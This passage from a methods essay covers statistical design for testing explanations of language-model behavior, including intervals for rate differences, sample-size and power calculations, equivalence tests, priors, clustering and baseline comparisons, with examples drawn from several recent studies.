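Most claims about explanations concern a difference between two rates, and the difference needs an interval of its own. A method published by the statistician Robert Newcombe in 1998 builds one from the two Wilson intervals. With observed rates p₁ and p₂, lower limits l₁ and l₂, and upper limits u₁ and u₂, the interval runs

from (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²) to (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

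Gemma made 26 errors in 30 responses before the renaming and 1 in 30 after it, a difference of 83 points with an interval of 62 to 92 points. The whole interval is above CHIVE's 30-point threshold, so these 60 responses are enough to settle the claim about this prompt.

Much smaller batches would usually have been enough to detect an effect this large. With 10 responses in each, a result of 9 errors against 0 gives an interval from 49 to 98 points, still above the 30-point threshold. With 5 in each, 4 errors against 0 gives an interval from 19 to 96 points, which shows that the renaming affects the error rate but not that it does so by at least 30 points. If the true error rates are the ones observed, batches of 5 would have detected the effect about 80% of the time (by Fisher's exact test at the 5% level).

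Bowyer and colleagues find Newcombe's interval harder to implement than a Bayesian one. They prefer to draw a few thousand random rates from each Beta posterior, subtract them in pairs and take the middle 95% of the differences. Either method works for separate batches.

When a tester runs each of 100 prompts once with the edit and once without, the results come in pairs, and an interval that accounts for the pairing will usually be narrower. Bowyer and colleagues have a Bayesian method for this case too, but in Arawjo's simulations an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage (91.7% against 89.0%) and ran much faster.

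### Choosing the number in advance

A power calculation gives the number of probes to collect, whereas an interval describes data the tester already has. To do the calculation, the tester first has to guess the true rates. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used power analyses this way to decide how many questions to sample for a benchmark, and ran others before recruiting survey participants.

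The table gives the number of probes needed for several claims, assuming that the grader makes no mistakes, the probes are independent (correlated ones carry less information), and the tester doesn't stop early when the results look good.

| What the tester wants to show | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is above 90%, with no failures allowed | 29 |
| Accuracy is above 95%, with no failures allowed | 59 |
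| Accuracy is above 99%, with no failures allowed | 299 |
| Accuracy is above 80%, when it is really 90% | 82, with up to 10 failures |
| An edit changes the behavior rate, when it really raises it from 50% to 80% | 39 per batch |
| The same, when it really raises it from 50% to 65% | 170 per batch |
| The same, when it really raises it from 50% to 53% | 4,356 per batch |
| An edit changes the rate by more than 30 points, when it really raises it from 25% to 75% | 74 per batch |
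| An edit changes a 50% rate by less than 15 points, when it really does nothing | 191 per batch |

The first three rows come from one short calculation. If the true accuracy were only 90%, the chance of 29 correct predictions in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. That is below 5%, so a perfect score on 29 probes shows at 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 90%. With 28 probes the chance is 5.2%, which is just too high. (Failures confined to rare inputs could still escape all 299 probes in the third row.)

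These are the smallest possible numbers, and a good explanation will often fail such a strict test. An explanation with 95% accuracy passes 29 probes without a failure only 23% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy does so 75% of the time. For most purposes, it is better to allow a single failure. This raises the requirement to 46 probes, but the explanation with 99% accuracy then passes 92% of the time.

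The fourth row accounts for this second risk. It limits the chance of passing an explanation with 80% accuracy to 5%, and gives one with 90% accuracy at least an 80% chance of passing. The smallest test that does both has 82 probes and requires at least 72 correct predictions. Adding an 83rd probe lowers the power from 80.6% to 79.5%, because it adds another chance to fail and the tester still can't allow an 11th failure without exceeding the 5% limit. *KinyaMed* (2026), which describes the planning of a medical test set, deals with this by requiring the power to stay above 80% at the chosen size and the next nine sizes.

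The same paper shows how much the required number of cases depends on the guess about the true rate. Its test must show that a system catches more than 91% of critical cases, with the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval above that figure. This takes 145 cases if the system really catches 97%, 365 if it catches 95%, and 1,535 if it catches 93%. Someone who plans for 95% when the true rate is 93% will probably get an inconclusive result, even though the system exceeds the 91% threshold.

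For two batches, the approximate number of responses in each is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5% and the 0.84 provides 80% power. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. That is why 39 responses become 170 when a 30-point rise shrinks to 15 points.

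This formula is for detecting any change. Showing that a change exceeds a threshold takes more responses, because the number needed depends on the distance between the real effect and the threshold. If an edit raises a rate from 25% to 75%, detecting the change takes only about 15 responses per batch, but putting the lower end of the interval above 30 points takes about 74. If the real effect is exactly 30 points, no number of responses will reliably show that it is larger than 30.

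Small effects take many tests to detect even without a threshold. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details in job, loan and university applications that changed a model's decision without appearing in its stated reasons. Using 2,500 pairs of applications, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. Most of the biases they found in hiring were between 3 and 5 points. Pairing let them test each detail on 766 to 2,500 pairs, fewer than the 4,356 per batch in the table. The two versions of an application differ only in the detail under test, so most of what makes an applicant strong or weak cancels out.

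*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, re-examines some earlier studies that asked each question five times. Five repeats gave a 15% to 23% chance of detecting an effect that is large by convention, and reaching an 80% chance took 15 to 25 repeats. Five responses were enough for Gemma's parameter names only because that effect is far larger.

### Showing that an edit has no effect

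With the explanatory comment in Gemma's script, errors fell only from 26 in 30 to 22 in 30. This difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the comment had no effect. Newcombe's interval runs from a 33-point drop to a 7-point rise, so these data can't rule out that the comment prevented more than a third of the errors.

Small tests often miss real effects. With 30 responses per batch, a real rise from 50% to 65% will go undetected about four times in five. This matters for explanations because testers often need to rule out a rival cause by showing that changing it does little or nothing.

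An equivalence test can show this. Like the test on the giraffe estimates, it assumes a sizable effect until the data rule one out. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, which must show both that the effect is below the upper margin and that it is above the lower one. In practice, the tester calculates a 90% interval, since each test allows a 5% error on its own side, and checks that all of it lies within the margins.

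With a margin of 15 points and a behavior that occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses can't pass this test. Even if the behavior occurs 15 times in each batch, the 90% interval runs from about −21 to +21 points. Batches with identical results would need about 61 responses each to pass. To have an 80% chance of passing when the edit has no effect, the tester needs 191 per batch.

A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points and finds the two languages equivalent for all 12 models whose scores were high enough to compare. Four of the 12 also showed a significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

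A result can also fail an equivalence test without showing that the effect is large. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) measured how strongly Gemma 4 favored the first of two conflicting documents, using 13 pairs of words under ten conditions. It counted a preference as trivial if it was under 0.15 nats (odds of about 1.16 to 1). None of the ten conditions passed. In eight of them, the whole 90% interval lay beyond the margin, so the preference was not trivial. In the other two, the interval crossed the margin, so 13 items weren't enough to tell whether the preference was trivial.

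Pairing saves a lot of probes here too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original, to within a margin m. The number depends on how often the two models disagree about a question, in the sense that one gets it right and the other doesn't. If that share is d, Singh's formula is

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × d / m².

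On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, compressed models typically disagree with their originals 14% of the time, and a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions. On GPQA, which is harder, they disagree less often, and 749 questions are enough. Tightening the margin from 2 points to 1 quadruples the number of questions. Likewise, if a tester runs each prompt with and without an edit that should be irrelevant, the number of prompts needed depends on how often the behavior appears in one version and not the other.

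Singh's numbers are too low, though. The 0.84 gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of succeeding, but both must succeed. If the true difference is zero, each fails 20% of the time, and they never fail together, so the power is 60% and not the 80% that Singh states. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 corrects this and raises the MMLU figure to about 3,000. (The last row of the table uses 1.28.)

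Researchers disagree about whether the equivalence margin must be chosen before seeing the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin the data support. Its experiments have over 11,000 paired trials, enough for a trivially small effect to be statistically significant, so a bound on the effect's size is much more useful than a significance test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins in the same way but warns that they show only which effects the data exclude. They don't establish equivalence, because any dataset will support some margin if it is wide enough. For one of the paper's results, the tightest margin the data support is 0.427, and the paper calls that result inconclusive rather than null.

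The warning seems right. Reporting the tightest margin is good practice, since readers can compare it with whatever difference matters to them. But a tester who wants to claim that an edit has no real effect has to fix the margin in advance, like any other threshold.

### Starting from a prior belief

The numbers so far apply equally to every explanation, but testers rarely treat all explanations alike. An explanation that resembles dozens of confirmed ones seems to need less evidence than a strange one, and Bayesian methods account for this by giving the familiar one a higher prior probability.

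Suppose an explanation's predictions will be correct 90% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if its only rival is right instead. Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds in favor of the explanation by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each failure halves them. If the explanation is right, a tester who starts at even odds will typically need about 80 probes to become 95% confident in it. A tester who starts by giving it a 1% chance will typically need about 205.

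A prior can also describe the accuracy itself. If all accuracies are equally likely at the start, 28 correct predictions in a row make it 95% probable that the accuracy is above 90%, one fewer than the 29 in the table. A tester who already trusts the explanation strongly might use a Beta(19, 1) prior, which is equivalent to having seen 18 correct predictions and no failures, and would need only 10 more. A skeptic with a Beta(2, 2) prior, equivalent to having seen one correct prediction and one failure, would need 43 more.

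Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals but object to priors like the second one. They use the flat prior throughout, so that the data alone determine the error bars. An informative prior can give narrower intervals, they write, but it works best only when it matches the truth, which testers usually don't know. They also cite Bradley Efron and Andrew Gelman for the objection that the choice of prior can be arbitrary and bias the result, though Gelman is a Bayesian and was writing in the voice of an imagined opponent. Arawjo avoids Bayesian intervals for single rates to keep to one statistical framework, even though one of them did about as well as Wilson.

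An explanation with 85% accuracy has a 20% chance of getting all 10 predictions right, and one with exactly 90% accuracy has a 35% chance. With 29 probes, those chances fall to 0.9% and 4.7%. The confident tester therefore uses 19 fewer probes but runs a much higher risk of passing a bad explanation. Anyone who doesn't share that confidence has no reason to accept the result, and the person most confident in an explanation is likely to be the one who wrote it.

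A prior is easier to defend when it comes from a record, such as the share of earlier explanations from the same pipeline that survived testing. Publishing the raw counts also lets skeptics apply their own priors. Estimates from different priors move closer together as results accumulate. After 285 correct predictions in 300 probes, the flat, confident and skeptical priors give average accuracies of 94.7%, 95.0% and 94.4%.

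## Choosing inputs and counting independent observations

Three hundred responses can carry as much information as 300 independent observations or as little as three, depending on how many prompts they come from. Thirty of Gemma's responses to the animation script are independent observations of how Gemma handles that script, but they amount to little more than one observation for a claim about scripts in general, because anything that makes this script unusually hard for Gemma affects all 30.

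### More prompts or more responses

Suppose a behavior occurs in 50% of responses overall, but half of the prompts produce it 80% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. A tester can be unlucky in the choice of prompts or in the model's responses to them. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures both risks. Each prompt's rate is 0.3 away from the overall rate, so the between-prompt variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The within-prompt variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, for both kinds of prompt. With m randomly chosen prompts and k responses to each,

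variance of the estimated rate = between-prompt variance / m + within-prompt variance / (m × k).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same standard error. The table shows both for 300 responses.

| Prompts | Responses to each | Standard error | Effective sample size |
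|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30.1 points | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 9.8 points | 26 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.9 points | 71 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.8 points | 174 |
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 points | 300 |

Extra responses per prompt shrink only the second term of the formula. With 10 prompts, even a million responses to each would leave the effective sample size below 28. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general rule that, for a fixed total number of responses, one response per prompt is best as long as using a new prompt takes no extra resources.

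*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this on MMLU. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in a model's estimated accuracy. With the same budget, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as asking new questions first, then rewording questions once no new ones were left. Rewording questions still helped more than repeating them.

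### When repeated responses are worth buying

Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive. If a person has to write each test script by hand, the best number of responses per prompt is

k = √(cost of a prompt / cost of a response × within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance).

If a prompt costs as much as nine responses, k in the example above is √(9 × 0.16/0.09), or 4. A budget equal to the cost of 390 responses then covers 30 prompts with four responses each, which gives a standard error of 6.6 points. The same budget would cover 39 prompts with one response each (8.0 points) or 10 prompts with 30 responses each (9.8 points).

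Repeated responses also help when a tester has no more prompts to add. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two responses per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

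Repeats can do more when a tester runs the same prompts with and without an edit. Much of the difference between prompts then cancels, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains for comparisons between models, and the model's randomness makes up more of what is left. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one response to 10 on each side lowers the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, but the example uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired difference where its own assumptions give 1/12.)

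Some claims cover only a fixed list of prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For a list of N prompts, of which the tester runs m, the formula in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-prompt term by 1 − m/N, which is zero when the tester runs the whole list. If the whole list is 300 prompts, collecting four responses to each instead of one would reduce the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.2. For a claim about the wider population, the same 900 extra responses would reduce it only from 2.9 points to 2.1.

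With a fixed list of inputs, a tester may also need to repeat some of them to know how precise the estimate is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each. If all five runs of each task would give the same result, one run per task gives the exact score, but the tester can't know that without repeating some tasks. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and 220 random tasks a second time, and they narrow the interval when few of the pairs disagree. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, their intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs chosen uniformly at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. For a claim about a population of prompts, one response to each sampled prompt is enough, because the spread of the results already reflects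 both the choice of prompts and the variation between responses to the same prompt.

Claims about individual prompts always require several responses to the same prompt. A behavior rate of 50% could mean that every prompt produces the behavior half the time, or that half the prompts always produce it and the rest never do. One response per prompt isn't enough to tell these apart, or to tell which of two wordings produces the behavior more often. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares reading too much into a single response with the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat something that varies at random as if it were fixed. Each of CHIVE's claims is about one prompt, so its 30 responses per prompt make sense.

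An adaptive method can reduce the number of responses needed by choosing which prompt to run next, but it may leave some prompts untried for a while. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports results for one such method on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts for testing whether models comply with harmful requests. Once the method had collected as many responses as there were prompts, it had tried only 26% of the prompts, and its estimates for the rest came entirely from the prior.

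Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero, even though this removes most of the within-prompt variance by making the model give its most likely output every time. If the behavior depends on a single yes/no word, the prompts with rates of 20% and 80% would have rates of 0% and 100%. The between-prompt variance would rise from 0.09 to 0.25, and the standard error with 10 prompts would rise from 9.8 points to 15.8. The tester would also be studying a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

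### Clustered standard errors

Suppose a tester samples 30 responses to each of 10 prompts, and the behavior occurs in 150 of the 300. Treating the responses as independent observations gives a Wilson interval of 44% to 56%. With the rates in the example, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate only about 41% of the time.

A clustered standard error allows for results that come in related groups, such as responses to one prompt or questions about one passage. Miller recommends calculating it as follows:

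clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results i and j from the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

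The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in 10 languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Because the ratio varies this much, a tester has to calculate the correction rather than guess it.

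In its summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the tester drew independently. If the tester drew conversations from a log and took several prompts from each, the conversation is the cluster.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small test sets with related questions and found that clustered intervals, like ordinary ones, contained the true accuracy too rarely. The formula estimates the spread between clusters from only a handful of them, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for the error in that estimate. Even if the clusters' averages follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% clustered interval contains the true rate about 90% of the time with 10 equal clusters and about 85% of the time with five.

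In their comparison, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. It assumes that each cluster has its own accuracy, scattered around an overall accuracy by an unknown amount. It draws 10,000 random guesses at the overall accuracy and the amount of scatter, weights each guess by how well it predicts the number of correct answers in every cluster, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted overall accuracies as its interval.

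Anglin offers a simpler correction that needs only a calculator. It starts with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the between-prompt share of the total variance. In the example, this is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. The effective sample size is then

n / (1 + ρ(k − 1)),

or 300/11.44, which gives the same 26 as before. To allow for having only 10 prompts, Anglin multiplies this by (1.96/t)², where t is the equivalent of 1.96 for a small sample (2.26 for 10 clusters). That leaves about 20, and a Wilson interval with 20 observations runs from 30% to 70%.

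In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person and ρ near 0.1, intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Even with a correlation that weak, the same number of texts gives a less precise estimate when the clusters are larger. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error on its accuracy is 4.3 points with 400 texts in clusters of 10, but 9.3 points if the clusters have 50 texts each.

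### Prompts that are nearly the same

Different prompts can also be near-duplicates. Karvonen and colleagues found large sets of almost identical prompts in WildChat, sent by automated tools that reused a template to generate images or label data. CHIVE groups prompts whose first 100 characters match, ignoring differences in spacing, and keeps at most five from each group.

The cap stops one template from dominating the data, but the five prompts that remain are still correlated. If they are as correlated as repeated responses to one prompt in the example (ρ = 0.36), they count as about two independent observations. Matching on the opening also misses templates that start with something variable, such as a customer's name. A tester who finds prompts from such a template can keep one of them or treat them all as one cluster.

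Inputs that a single model writes are harder to deal with. CHIVE's second source of prompts is PETRI, a tool in which an auditor model (here Claude Sonnet 4.6) plays the user in risky scenarios. CHIVE ran 173 scenarios twice each and cut the conversations off at every turn, which gave 2,061 prompts for Qwen3-8B. That is about 12 prompts per scenario, many of which share most of their text, so standard errors should be clustered by scenario.

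Clustering by scenario still wouldn't account for the auditor's habits, because the same model played the user every time. With only one writer, a tester can't estimate how much results vary between writers. Testers can fix this by having several models and some people write prompts, or by comparing the results with real traffic, as Karvonen and colleagues do.

### Which inputs the explanation is about

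Random prompts from natural traffic show how well an explanation predicts the model in ordinary use, but most may be irrelevant to the explanation. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a function like `randomNum`, 3,000 random prompts will include about three. Someone who predicted "no range error" every time would be right at least 99.9% of the time and learn almost nothing about parameter names.

Generated edits are much more efficient. Every version of Gemma's script with new parameter names tests the explanation directly. But the edited scripts all resemble the original, and testers only try the edits they think of.

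Inputs near the boundary of an explanation show where it stops working. Names like `max` and `min` suggest a range and `a` and `b` don't, but `size` and `start` are ambiguous. Two people who accept the explanation might make opposite predictions about those ambiguous names, which would show that it is too vague. CHIVE tried one less obvious pair, `multiplier` and `offset`, and found that it suppressed the error, as neutral names do.

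A tester can also look for adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make the explanation fail, such as a script with neutral names that Gemma still misreads. The failure rate among these inputs depends mostly on how hard the tester searched, so it is a poor estimate of how often users will run into a failure.

The choice of inputs can greatly change the conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts for training models to give more faithful reasoning. The method gained 35 points on questions with a planted hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

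### Sampling by group and reweighting

In stratified sampling, a tester divides the inputs into groups (strata), samples from each one separately, and then weights each group's result by its share of the target distribution. Suppose 90% of a service's traffic is routine, 8% is near the explanation's boundary and 2% is adversarial. The explanation predicts the model correctly on 98% of routine inputs, 70% of boundary inputs and 40% of adversarial ones. Its accuracy on this traffic is

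0.90 × 98% + 0.08 × 70% + 0.02 × 40% = 94.6%.

A test set with equal numbers from each group would give an unweighted accuracy of 69%. On a second service, where 50% of inputs are routine, 40% are near the boundary and 10% are adversarial, the accuracy would be 81%. The tester can calculate this without new probes if accuracy within each group is the same on both services.

The variance of a weighted result is the sum of each group's squared weight times p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy in that group and n is the number of probes in it. The table applies this formula to three ways of dividing 300 probes, each on a different prompt.

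| Routine, boundary and adversarial probes | Standard error, first service | Standard error, second service |
|---|---|---|
| 270, 24 and 6 | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 219, 64 and 17 | 1.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 100, 100 and 100 | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |

The first row divides the probes in proportion to the first service's traffic. The second minimizes the error for that service by taking more probes from groups that are large or hard to predict, which requires guessing each group's accuracy. Equal groups seem best for most explanations. They measure accuracy on the first service about as well as a simple random sample of 300 (also 1.3 points), and they provide 100 probes near the boundary instead of about 24. Taking extra probes from a small group and then giving them less weight is a simple form of importance sampling.

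Stratifying helps little when the groups give similar results. In Messing's MMLU data, differences between subject categories accounted for only 7.7% of the variance, so dividing the questions by subject would barely improve the estimate. Weighting also can't make up for a group that has no probes.

### Several versions of the same edit

An edit is also a sample, because "give the parameters neutral names" describes many possible edits. In CHIVE's reproducibility check, a fresh agent makes each edit again. Between 88% and 90% of claims held up in each of the five datasets, which covered three target models and both sources of prompts. Some of the failures were probably due to chance, since an effect that barely qualified the first time could easily fall short the second time.

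The result is reassuring, but it applies to claims that had already passed a filter for concrete causes. Vaguer explanations would probably do worse. Karvonen and colleagues added the check because some behaviors, such as whether a story's main character is called Sarah or Anna, can change for no apparent reason when the wording changes slightly.

When a claim covers many prompts, a tester can vary the edit without running more tests by using `a` and `b` in one script, `p` and `q` in the next, and so on. If every script uses the same edit, any peculiarity of that edit affects every result, and adding scripts doesn't average it out.

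The same applies to the grader. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of grading model and its interactions with the items and the grading prompt accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt took nine times as many grading calls as a single pass and cut the standard error by 49%. Using five wordings and repeating every grading call eight times took 120 times as many calls as a single pass and cut the error by only another 5%.

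## Comparing the explanation with rivals and with no explanation

An explanation can seem to help readers predict a model's outputs without adding any information. Suppose a model approves 90% of loan applications, and the explanation for one approval is that the applicant has a steady job. A reader who then expects the model to approve the next applicant will be right about 90% of the time, but so will someone who always guesses "approved" without seeing the explanation.

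To find out what the explanation contributes, a tester needs a baseline predictor, which guesses the model's behavior without seeing the explanation. The gain is the difference between the two scores:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The baseline predictor should see everything except the explanation. In the two-step test that Hong and Roth use, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question, both with and without the explanation.

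A good baseline leaves less room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room that is left. They call the result the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it made the predictions less accurate. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, an NSG of 0.36.

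### Where the gain comes from

Mayne and colleagues drew their 7,000 pairs of questions equally from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and used five predictor models. Without explanations, the predictors' average accuracy was between 64% and 75% for the 18 models studied, so most of their success did not depend on the explanations. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, and all 18 confidence intervals were above zero.

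Some explanations fail badly, which the averages don't show. The NSG was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions clearly worse (−30%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. For between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even after seeing the explanation.

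The gain also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak predictor, from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalizing, with an NSG of 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Part of the gain came from reducing false predictions of change. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B predicted a different answer in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. A rule that always predicts "same answer as before" would never make this error, so it is worth including as a second baseline.

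The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest gain of all 18 models when the baseline predictor saw the model's answer to the original question, but the highest gain in its family when the predictor saw only the new question. The model gives nearly the same answer to everything, so seeing one answer helps a lot in predicting the others.

Mayne and colleagues also checked whether any sensible explanation would do. They replaced each explanation with one from another family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Gemma 3 it fell from 35.0% to 33.2%. Across the five families, 88% to 95% of the gain survived the swap. Mayne and colleagues emphasize the remainder, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. For a tester, the part that survived seems more important.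 It means that a positive gain is weak evidence that the model's own account is better than an outsider's guess. (The outsider's guess may also be right, since models often reason alike.)

A model's randomness limits how high the NSG can go. Mayne and colleagues calculated that always predicting Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would give an NSG of 78%, so the measured 36% is a little under half of the maximum.

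### A paired test of the gain

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 probes right without the explanation and 78 right with it. The gain is 8 points and the NSG is 27%, which would be typical in the study by Mayne and colleagues. To judge whether the gain could be due to chance, a tester should look at how individual predictions changed.

| | Right with the explanation | Wrong with the explanation |
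|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 64 | 6 |
| Wrong without it | 14 | 16 |

With the explanation, 14 predictions changed from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. The other 80 came out the same either way, so they provide no evidence about which condition is better, and McNemar's test uses only the 20 that changed. If the explanation made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur 11.5% of the time. The exact p-value is therefore about 0.12, so these 100 probes are not enough to conclude that the explanation helps.

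Pairing still makes the test more sensitive. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 100 probes, the p-value would be 0.26, and an approximate 95% interval for the gain would run from −4 to 20 points, compared with −1 to 17 with pairing. If the true rates match this example, a paired test needs about 240 probes for 80% power, while an unpaired one needs about 470 in each set. Far fewer probes are needed if the explanation rarely turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, because six corrections and no new errors would give a p-value of 0.03.

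The explanation may not have caused all of the 20 changes, since a language model can give different predictions for the same question. Running the baseline predictor twice shows how many predictions change between identical runs.

### Studies that found little or no gain

An earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), used factual yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Explanations raised the average accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a predictor by about 31 points and that of GPT-4.1, a stronger predictor, by about 15.

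These gains are much larger than the ones Mayne and colleagues found, but the scoring inflates them. Hong and Roth let the predictors decline to guess and counted every refusal as a wrong prediction. In one condition, the explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, mostly by making it more willing to guess. The share of questions it answered rose from 76.8% to 91.9%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If a coin toss had settled each refusal, the gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15.

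Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, who had to guess every time. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, which is worrying because their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. There were 100 questions of each of seven types, so the accuracy gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. By McNemar's test, that gain would be significant only if no more than about 50 predictions had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

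In 2023, Mills and colleagues tested four explanation methods on two small models. Averaged across topics, none of the methods did better than a control with no explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's claims to test three tools that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into learned features, each with a short description. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received Gemma's transcript and a claim about an edit, and gave the probability that the claim was true. When it had one of the tools, it could also query that tool several times before answering.

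On 1,294 claims, the transcript alone gave an AUROC of 0.814. Under various limits on the number of queries and the amount of text returned, the tools changed this by between −0.012 and +0.004. Every 95% interval included zero, so these differences are probably noise. One table in the paper gives a change of −0.012 for the natural-language autoencoder, and another implies −0.006 for what appears to be the same setup. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

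The tools changed some of the yes/no answers from the predictor, Opus. Karvonen and colleagues report how often each tool did this and in which direction. The table converts their rounded percentages into approximate counts and applies the paired interval from the previous example.

| Tool | Predictions corrected | Predictions spoiled | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 60 | 71 | −0.9 points (−2.6 to +0.9) |
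| Natural-language autoencoder | 71 | 99 | −2.2 points (−4.2 to −0.2) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 56 | 82 | −2.0 points (−3.7 to −0.2) |

All three tools introduced more errors into the predictions than they corrected. Most changes were toward "this edit has no effect", which is correct only when the edit doesn't matter. A general shift like this can lower accuracy while leaving AUROC almost unchanged. The true intervals are somewhat wider than these, because several claims can come from the same investigation.

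In one case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals without being told which streamer. It filled in "xqc", copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. In another case, the descriptions showed that Gemma had memorized a false explanation of a piece of code, and the predictor correctly changed its answer.

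### What the null result rules out

For this predictor and these claims, the data leave little room for a gain in accuracy of more than a point or two.

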